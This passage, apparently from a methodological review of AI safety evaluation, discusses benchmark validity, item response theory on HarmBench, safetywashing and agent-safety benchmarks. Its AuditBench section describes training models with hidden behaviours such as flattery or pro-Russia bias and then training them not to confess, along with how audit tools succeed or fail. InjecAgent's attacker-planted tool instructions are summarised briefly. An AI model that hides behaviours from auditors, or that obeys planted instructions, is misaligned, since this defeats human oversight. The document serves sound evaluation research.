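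Test questions can leak into training data. A model that has seen the answer to a question responds to it differently from one that has not, so the question no longer compares the two fairly. MLCommons keeps its 12,000 official prompts secret, publishes only a tenth of a separate practice set, and holds more prompts in reserve to rotate in and check for signs of overfitting. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues point out that testing a hosted model usually means sending the prompts to its developer.

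Secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust MLCommons, because they cannot inspect AILuminate's official prompts or the exact make-up of its judges. By contrast, anyone can check an octane rating by buying the reference fuels.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

The closest AI counterpart to adding a weighed amount of lead to pure water is to train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then see whether the misbehaviour is detected by an audit, meaning an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers call models trained this way "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

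Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and KTO also penalises answers that do.

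The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model until it had produced 25,000 tokens of its own text, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write many different fragments of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Another tool, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them. Only a reference sample of models with known faults could show that honesty steering does harm in this setting, since it seems like something that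 should help.

The detection rates have no blank to go with them. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the results show how often the auditor finds a fault and not how often it would accuse a model without one. Ten guesses also leave room for luck. An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without speaking to the model. The agent does not have the list, but flattery is an easy guess. Giving an auditor no access to the model at all and collecting its ten guesses would show how much of the 35.5% comes from guessing. (Llama also had quirks of its own before the training, so some "wrong" guesses may describe real faults.)

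### Is the planted behaviour really there?

A chemist who weighs lead into a bottle knows how much it contains, but training a behaviour into a model is less exact. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its trained behaviour. They report that every model met the fairly weak requirement of showing its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

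*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models before using them in a different experiment. The researchers registered two criteria in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for how much more often it did so than the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The other six may still have the behaviour in a weaker form or in situations that the prompts did not cover. But if an audit misses the behaviour in one of those six, it is unclear whether the audit or the model is at fault, and a reference material is supposed to remove that doubt.

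### Planted and natural faults

A behaviour deliberately trained into a model may not respond to an audit as it would if it had arisen by accident. This is the question of commutability again, and comparing model organisms with each other gives some evidence on it. In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were trained into models using different methods. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on non-confessing answers, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group, but on the models trained with KTO they averaged more than 3 points worse than ordinary conversation. The training methods give such different results that they cannot all produce accurate substitutes for a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that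 nobody knows which comes closest, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model organism.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that show a planted quirk equally often, in 71% of cases. One still chats normally, while the other has lost fluency and repeats itself. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, turns up words related to the quirk more often in the model that chats normally. So two samples with the same assigned value give different readings on the same instrument, because training changed other things about them.

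Across 19 such models, the logit lens did better on those that kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Still, an auditor looks unlikely to be able to correct results simply by allowing for how much damage the training did, given the results from Wang and colleagues' own set of medical models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers based on a patient's gender, age or race, and audited 163 versions in which the bias had taken hold. A related tool found more information about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they did not show that preserving a model's abilities causes an audit to succeed or fail.

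Results on planted faults could overstate or understate how well a test finds natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, which would make planted faults easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training. But they also trained their models to resist confessing, which may make planted faults harder to find than accidental ones.

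None of these experiments compares a planted behaviour with the same behaviour arising naturally. That comparison would need several models with natural faults already found by other means, and auditors who did not know about those faults. One suitable example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users found that it flattered them excessively. Flattery is one of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, so a saved copy of that version would let auditors check their tools on a natural case, but outside researchers do not have one.

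## Internal structure: does one score reflect one attribute?

The Epoch Capabilities Index describes a model's capability with one number, and safety leaderboards do the same for safety. Evaluators can partly check whether one number is enough by looking at which models pass which items, without a reference model or any outside outcome. If all the answers depend on a single attribute, one latent variable (an unobserved quantity estimated from the answers) should account for the pattern of passes and failures.

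Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, makes this precise. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety test might just be its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. Epoch AI fits the same curve to whole benchmarks.

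Take a model A with an ability of 0 and a model B with an ability of 1.5.

| | Easy item (b = −1, a = 1) | Hard item (b = 1, a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (θ = 1.5) | 92% | 73% |

For model A on the hard item, a(θ − b) is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, which gives 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. The two models differ by 61 percentage points on the hard item and by 19 on the easy one.

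If the formula is right, B has the better chance on every item with positive discrimination, and A's answers to different items are independent given its ability. A therefore passes both items 0.73 × 0.12, or about 9%, of the time. If models that pass one copyright prompt pass other copyright prompts more often than their overall ability predicts, something besides θ is affecting the answers. A low pass rate on copyright prompts alone would not show this, because those prompts might be harder.

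### Testing for more than one dimension

To allow for several attributes, statisticians give each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them. The term a(θ − b) becomes a sum:

a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …

With more than one dimension, a model can be good at refusing direct requests and bad at protecting copyright. Extra dimensions nearly always improve the fit to the answers used in the fitting, so a fairer test is to hide some answers and predict them. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual answer. Perfect prediction scores 0, and assigning 50% to every answer scores 0.693.

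Parallel analysis is another common check. It calculates how much variation each successive dimension explains and keeps only the dimensions that explain more than the corresponding ones in random data of the same size.

An exploratory analysis lets every item depend on every dimension, and the researcher then interprets the result. A confirmatory analysis assigns items to named dimensions in advance. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used knowledge test, takes the confirmatory approach because an exploratory analysis produces its dimensions rather than testing a hypothesis that the data could reject. Item response methods of either kind need results for individual items, not just total scores, although the AI models being tested need not all answer the same items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack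 of such data worsens benchmarks' validity problems.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

HELM Safety publishes item-level results, and Stewart and colleagues used them to test whether "harmful refusal" could be a single attribute. They started from Borsboom's requirement that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it. Of the 87 models on the leaderboard, 81 had complete data.

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets might measure refusal of harmful requests, but three of them were saturated. A response counted as a pass only if both judge models gave it full marks. Even so, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. When almost every model passes almost every item, the results show little pattern to analyse, although these datasets might still separate weaker models. HarmBench, the fourth dataset, had a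 pass rate of 0.67 and 398 usable items.

Stewart and colleagues held out a fifth of the responses in each of five random splits and fitted various statistical models to the rest. The last column shows each log-loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the fitted model gave to the actual response.

| Fit | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
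| Equal discrimination for all items | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory two-parameter | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Standard, contextual and copyright prompts | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm topics | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The log-loss of 0.470 makes a single dimension look worse than it is. The two-parameter model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit the visible responses at least as well. But the published fit statistics imply that its log-loss on those responses is also about 0.47, compared with about 0.31 for the equal-discrimination model. The software probably settled on a poor solution. Stewart and colleagues base their main comparison on the best one-dimensional fit, which has a log-loss of 0.322. The model with three named factors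 has a lower log-loss in all five splits.

One dimension is therefore not enough, but it captures a lot. A forecast based only on the overall pass rate would score about 0.63. Accounting for a single ability and the differences between items achieves more than four-fifths of the improvement from 0.63 to 0.258. The number of dimensions is also uncertain. The seven harm topics predict slightly better than the three prompt types but need many more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues prefer the prompt types.

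In the three-factor fit, a model's ability on standard prompts (direct requests) correlates at 0.785 with its ability on contextual prompts, which wrap the request in a longer scenario. The copyright factor correlates less with both, at 0.451 with standard prompts and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can pass without refusing the request.

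Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench would measure one attribute without its copyright prompts by removing them and comparing a one-dimensional model with a two-dimensional one. The two-dimensional model did better in every split, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293, but this raises the typical probability given to the observed outcome only from about 75% to 76%. They accept that the result does not establish two separate constructs. Contextual prompts are longer, for example, and models might respond differently to long prompts. For many purposes it would be reasonable to treat the remaining prompts as measuring roughly one thing.

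The judges could also cause some of the structure, for instance if they grade one type of prompt more leniently. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grading method, so their conclusion applies to the version that HELM runs.

### Equally able models from different developers

If refusal ability alone determines whether a model passes an item, two models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass it, whoever built them. When they aren't, psychometricians say the item shows differential item functioning. A difference in average refusal ability between two developers' models does not count, because the comparison is between models matched on ability.

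Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, the only two developers with at least eight models in the pool. Their average pass rates were similar, at 86.6% and 88.9%. For each item, the researchers sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and compared the odds of passing within each band. If 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 2 of 4 Anthropic models in a band pass an item, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands:

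α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N).

In each band, A and B are the numbers of passes and fails for one developer's models, C and D are the same counts for the other developer's, and N is the number of models. An α of 1 means no difference. With 398 items, a few will have extreme ratios by chance, so Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer differences. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than the most extreme ratio in 95% of the simulations.

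Matching models on a single overall ability produced 13 flagged items. Matching them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability left one flag, and matching within the seven harm topics left two, both about cybercrime. A second method, which treats ability as continuous, gave 17 flags for the single score and two for the three separate scores.

Combining items that measure different abilities can produce such flags. Suppose one developer's models are better at withholding copyrighted text and another's are better at refusing direct requests, but their total scores are equal. If we match the models on total score, the copyright items will seem to favour the first developer, but this difference disappears if we match them on copyright ability instead.

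The flags may also have disappeared because the narrower ability estimates come from the same items under test, so they can absorb a real difference between developers, as Stewart and colleagues point out. Weaker differences also remain. At a looser threshold, the number of flags fell from 94 to 50, which is still more than the 20 or so expected by chance among 398 items. Models from one developer are also not independent of each other. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice in the pool, with and without extended thinking, which could make Anthropic's responses look more distinctive than they are.

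No items met the strict threshold when the same method was used to compare closed models with open ones, even though the average pass rate was 77.6% for closed models and 50.7% for open ones. Items can work the same way for two groups that differ widely in overall safety.

### Separating capability from size

Researchers have far more data on capability than on safety. For whole-benchmark scores they often use factor analysis, which writes a model's scores as

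x = Lf + e.

The factors f are the latent capabilities, the loadings L give the effect of each factor on each score, and e is error specific to each benchmark, such as the effect of an answer format that some models handle badly. Computer scientists often use principal component analysis instead. It has no error term, so it treats such effects as part of capability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The subtasks all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. Model size, measured in parameters, explained 47% of the variation in this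 factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size.

His alternative, the "structured capabilities model", puts size into the equation for each capability:

f = w log(n) + ε,

where n is the number of parameters and w is how strongly the capability grows with size. If w is 0.5, a model ten times larger should have 1.15 more of the capability (0.5 × ln 10). The residual ε shows whether a model is better or worse than its size predicts. The error term e stays in place, so quirks of a single subtask need not affect the capability estimates. Kearns also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing.

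With these changes, no single factor dominates. The three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and semantic intuition, and the third as multi-step reasoning, which mostly appears in the largest models.

Kearns's results suggest that the S-shaped transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, although he credits the size term with exposing that factor as an illusion. When he used the transformation without the size term, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved two statistics that balance fit against complexity, but made the measures of absolute fit slightly worse.

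A factor related to model size is not necessarily just a proxy for size. Larger models may really be more capable, and size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor.

Kearns then tested prediction by withholding one subtask at a time. He used the lowest 80% of the subtask's scores to learn how it relates to the capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average gap came from one subtask. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than principal components is therefore weak, although both clearly beat size alone.

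### Safety scores that pull in opposite directions

Kearns's subtasks all rise together to some degree, but safety benchmarks do not. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

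The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01). HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89, so averaging them counts much the same behaviour twice. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

The statistical criteria disagreed about whether to keep two factors or three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion. They also warn that their factor names summarise patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs. Individual items are even harder to measure reliably with so few models. When they split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Penalising extreme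 values raised this to 68%.

The negative correlations make it hard to choose a single score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in two ways. When all three were scored as their creators intended, the benchmarks partly cancelled each other out, and a test of 25 selected items reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. When OR-Bench-Hard was reversed, so that refusing harmless requests raises a model's score, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed version comes much closer to measuring one attribute, but that attribute is strictness, so a model that refused everything would rank first. The original version penalises needless refusals, as most users would want, but it combines attributes that conflict.

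### Does a useful score have to reflect one attribute?

A cost-of-living index combines the prices of things like rent, bread and bus fares. If rent makes up 40% of spending and rises by 10% while other prices stay the same, the index rises by 4%. Rent and bread don't become more expensive because of an underlying "cost of living", so the index is no worse if their prices move independently. Failing a test for a single dimension would therefore not be a good reason to reject the index.

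Psychometricians call such a measure formative, because the indicators make up the construct. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the indicators, as mathematical ability causes correct answers to maths questions. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) lists considerations for deciding between the two, including the direction of causality and whether the indicators are interchangeable. An exam with forty algebra questions still measures algebra if one is removed, only a little less precisely, whereas removing rent from a cost-of-living index changes what the index measures.

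A latent-variable model can be used to measure a single underlying attribute or only to summarize many scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses one to combine many benchmarks into a measure of quality, so that it can work out how the price of AI services has changed after accounting for improvements. It describes the model as an "aggregator of characteristics". A price index can use such a measure without claiming that one mental attribute lies behind it, though the measure still depends on which benchmarks are included.

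Someone could defend HarmBench as a summary of how often a model fails across a range of harms. The audit by Stewart and colleagues does not refute that reading, but it counts against the claim that a higher score reflects more of a single tendency to refuse.

Anyone who builds an index still has to justify its weights. Suppose model A passes 90% of HarmBench's standard and contextual prompts and 40% of its copyright prompts, while model B passes 75% and 95%. In a plain average, where copyright has a quarter of the weight, B scores higher, 80% to 77.5%. If copyright had 5% of the weight, A would score higher, 87.5% to 76%. A publisher worried about lawsuits and a government worried about weapons could reasonably choose different weights. A defender of HarmBench would have to explain why its mix of prompts reflects the importance of the harms.

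Treating a score as formative also means losing some useful checks. In a reflective test, an item that doesn't correlate with the others is suspect. In a formative index, such an item may be the only one that covers an important harm, so the correlations cannot show whether it belongs. The case for including it has to rest on expert judgement about the harms and evidence about what happens outside the test.

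### What a single dimension would leave open

If HarmBench had passed the test, we would still not know what its single dimension was. It might be how readily models refuse any request, harmful or not, or it might be general capability. Evaluators can investigate the second possibility by comparing safety scores with other measures.

The number of dimensions also depends on which models the researchers include. Height and vocabulary are strongly related among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age, but the relation would be much weaker among children of the same age. A pool of old and new language models is like the mixed-age group, because newer models tend to do better on almost everything.

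Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found such an effect on a leaderboard of recent models. Its 12 benchmarks had complete scores for 96 configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, compared with five in Kearns's data. To measure how dominant the leading factor was, Zhu extracted three anyway, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor, and adjusting for date reduced its share by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu does not treat the date effect as noise, since newer models have made real progress.

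Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of paid professional work measure something distinct. They did not form a factor of their own. With the linear methods that fitted best, three factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one did, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved the linear predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to professional work. Whether one dimension is enough can therefore depend on whether the goal is to describe the main pattern or to predict a particular score.

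There is some reason to expect language models' scores to reflect a single dimension. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesises that the models' shared training objective, predicting internet text, dominates performance across diverse benchmarks despite later training. This is plausible for tests of knowledge and reasoning but less convincing for refusals, which come largely from that later training, when developers make different choices about what a model should decline.

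Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusions to the 81 models in one release of HELM Safety. A pool of weaker models might restore useful variation to the three saturated datasets. If future models pass nearly all of HarmBench as well, its responses will vary too little for anyone to repeat the audit.

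## Comparison with other measures

A score that measures safety should agree with other measures of safety (convergent evidence) and differ from measures of other things, such as general capability (discriminant evidence). Evaluators can look for both by giving the same models several tests and comparing the results.

### Several traits, each measured several ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that psychologists need convergent and discriminant evidence together. Scores on every test depend on both the trait (their word for a construct) and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires about honesty may agree because both measure honesty, or because some people give flattering answers to any questionnaire. A researcher who measures only one trait or uses only one method cannot separate these explanations.

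Their solution is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlation between every pair of scores. They look for four things:

- The same trait measured by different methods should correlate well above zero.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
- Ideally, they should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
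- The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

Few of the tests they examined met the third requirement. In one study from the 1930s, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The children had probably formed a general impression of each classmate and rated every trait accordingly.

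A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with a test meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence, which a 1936 study compared with a test of mental alertness. Three of the social subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.33 with alertness subtests of a different type. These correlations therefore gave no evidence that the social subtests measured a separate ability.

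The same reasoning applies to a safety score. Suppose an evaluator measures safety and capability with a written quiz and with a set of agent tasks. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Pair of scores | Supports the safety quiz | Sinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety quiz and safety tasks | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Capability quiz and capability tasks | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Safety quiz and capability quiz | 0.30 | 0.80 |
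| Safety tasks and capability tasks | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Safety quiz and capability tasks | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Safety tasks and capability quiz | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the first set, the two safety measures agree with each other much more than either does with a capability measure. In the second, the safety quiz predicts capability on agent tasks (0.55) better than it predicts safety on agent tasks (0.30). A developer who saw only the 0.30 might take it as modest support for the quiz.

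Changing the method can also change the ranking of language models on a narrow topic. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) compared models on questions about Hinduism. Some models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom when they had to choose how a passage continues. The items may also have covered different parts of the subject, so the format may not be the whole cause.

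Random error makes all these correlations smaller. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the observed correlation is roughly the true one times √(r₁r₂). Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 would therefore correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured the same thing. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, correct for this by estimating each trait from several items, and they add significance tests, which the 1959 method lacks. They demonstrate the approach on data from 18,047 people, whereas AI evaluators rarely have more than a few dozen models.

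### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of safety scores with capability. It uses the term for presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. If a larger model scores higher on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable, its developer can advertise the higher score without having done any safety work.

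To measure general capability, they took 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, including GSM8K, and put the scores on a common scale. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. It captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

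In the table, a higher score on each benchmark always means safer.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising very capable models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
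| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, the first four tests in the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with capability or with the computing power used in training.

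Comparing AdvGLUE with GLUE comes close to a controlled experiment, because AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an ordinary test of language ability, and adds typos and distracting sentences to test robustness. AdvGLUE scores correlated with capability at 0.66, and scores on the unaltered GLUE questions correlated at 0.62. The alterations therefore did not separate robustness from general language ability.

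A benchmark's scoring formula can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of this, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is much worse, though both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores but only 0.20 with a measure that isolates calibration error.

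### Does a high correlation disqualify a test?

Some safety properties may improve as models become more capable. Similarly, a nurse who is good at arithmetic will probably make fewer mistakes with drug doses. A test of dosing accuracy would correlate strongly with arithmetic, but a hospital could still reasonably use it to decide who should prepare injections. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a desirable safety property and still correlate highly with capability. They argue that in that case researchers should work on something else, because the problem will probably shrink anyway as models improve.

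Whether the correlation matters depends on how someone uses the score. A buyer who wants a model that avoids common misconceptions can use TruthfulQA even if capability explains most of the differences in scores. But a developer who cites a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence of better safety methods needs to show that the score rose more than the gain in capability would predict. Testing one model before and after safety training would help, because its size and original training stay the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will follow such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular.

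They also point out that a low correlation does not show that a test is good. A random number generator would have a correlation of about zero. Campbell and Fiske argue more generally that researchers can prove a measure distinct only from the traits they include in the comparison.

WMDP scores have a correlation of −0.88 with capability, which ties them to capability just as closely as +0.88 would. Ren and colleagues still consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise its score by making a model more capable. WMDP may work well as a measure of how much dangerous knowledge a model has, but it gives little sign of whether the model would share that knowledge with someone who asked.

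The 26 models also ranged in size from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and correlations are usually higher across such a wide range. The figures may be lower for a buyer choosing between five leading models.

### Three agent-safety tests, three rankings

Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with capability. Two years later, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, also compared safety tests with each other. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks with the official code and scoring on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five models completed one of them, AgentDojo, which left three for the main comparison:

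- In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.
- In InjecAgent, the model works as an agent, and the results from its tools contain instructions planted by an attacker. The audit used 300 cases, and a model's score is the share of valid responses in which the attack failed.
- In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. The audit used 44 of them. The score starts from 1 and falls as the agent completes more of each task.

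Eighteen models had scores on all three. For R-Judge, the comparison uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. The table shows four of these models, with their ranks among the 18 in brackets.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
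| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A developer who relied on AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks last or next to last on R-Judge and InjecAgent. Across all the models scored on both benchmarks in each pair, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

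Random variation in the questions is an unlikely explanation. When Wang and colleagues split each test in half, the halves agreed closely, implying reliabilities of at least 0.96. But they ran each model only once, so they could not measure how much scores would change on a second run.

Llama-3.1-8B's scores are also hard to interpret. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak agent can do well without refusing anything. On InjecAgent, the model gave valid output in only 116 of the 300 cases. Its score would be 12% if every invalid response counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.

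### Why seven models were not enough

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm across 18 models. Early in the project, when they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. That looked like a trade-off, possibly because a cautious model might refuse harmful tasks but also call harmless records unsafe.

If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their Spearman correlation still varies around zero with a standard deviation of

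1 / √(n − 1).

The standard deviation of the correlation is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18, so the seven-model correlation of −0.64 is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The later figure isn't precise either. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. The same arithmetic applies to *Safetywashing*, where the correlation between two unrelated measures across 26 models would have a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval could therefore easily be chance, but the 0.89 for QuALITY could not.

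### Adjusting for knowledge

Two safety tests may agree only because both depend on capability. Partial correlation is a way of removing that shared influence. If x and y are the two scores and z is capability, the usual formula is

r(xy, given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose two safety scores each correlate with capability at 0.7 and with each other at 0.49. The numerator of their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, so capability accounts for all the correlation between them.

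Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks. They ranked the models on each safety score, on an outside measure, and on knowledge, measured as the average of two tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then predicted each model's other two ranks from its knowledge rank and kept the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. For example, a model that ranks 4th on AgentHarm but was predicted to rank 9th did five places better than expected. The partial rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

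One outside measure was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which tests whether an agent can do useful work. Another was safety on 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks.

| Safety score, adjusted for knowledge | Task success | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.72 |

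Knowledge correlated with task success at 0.60. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues detected no link between any of the safety scores and task success. This is weak discriminant evidence, because with 18 models they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. For AgentHarm, the 95% interval runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so it could still strongly favour agents that are bad at completing tasks of any kind.

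The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is the strongest result in the audit. If the models were independent, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so Wang and colleagues also resampled whole developers, which gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 for the correlation. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence about that attribute, not about safety in general.

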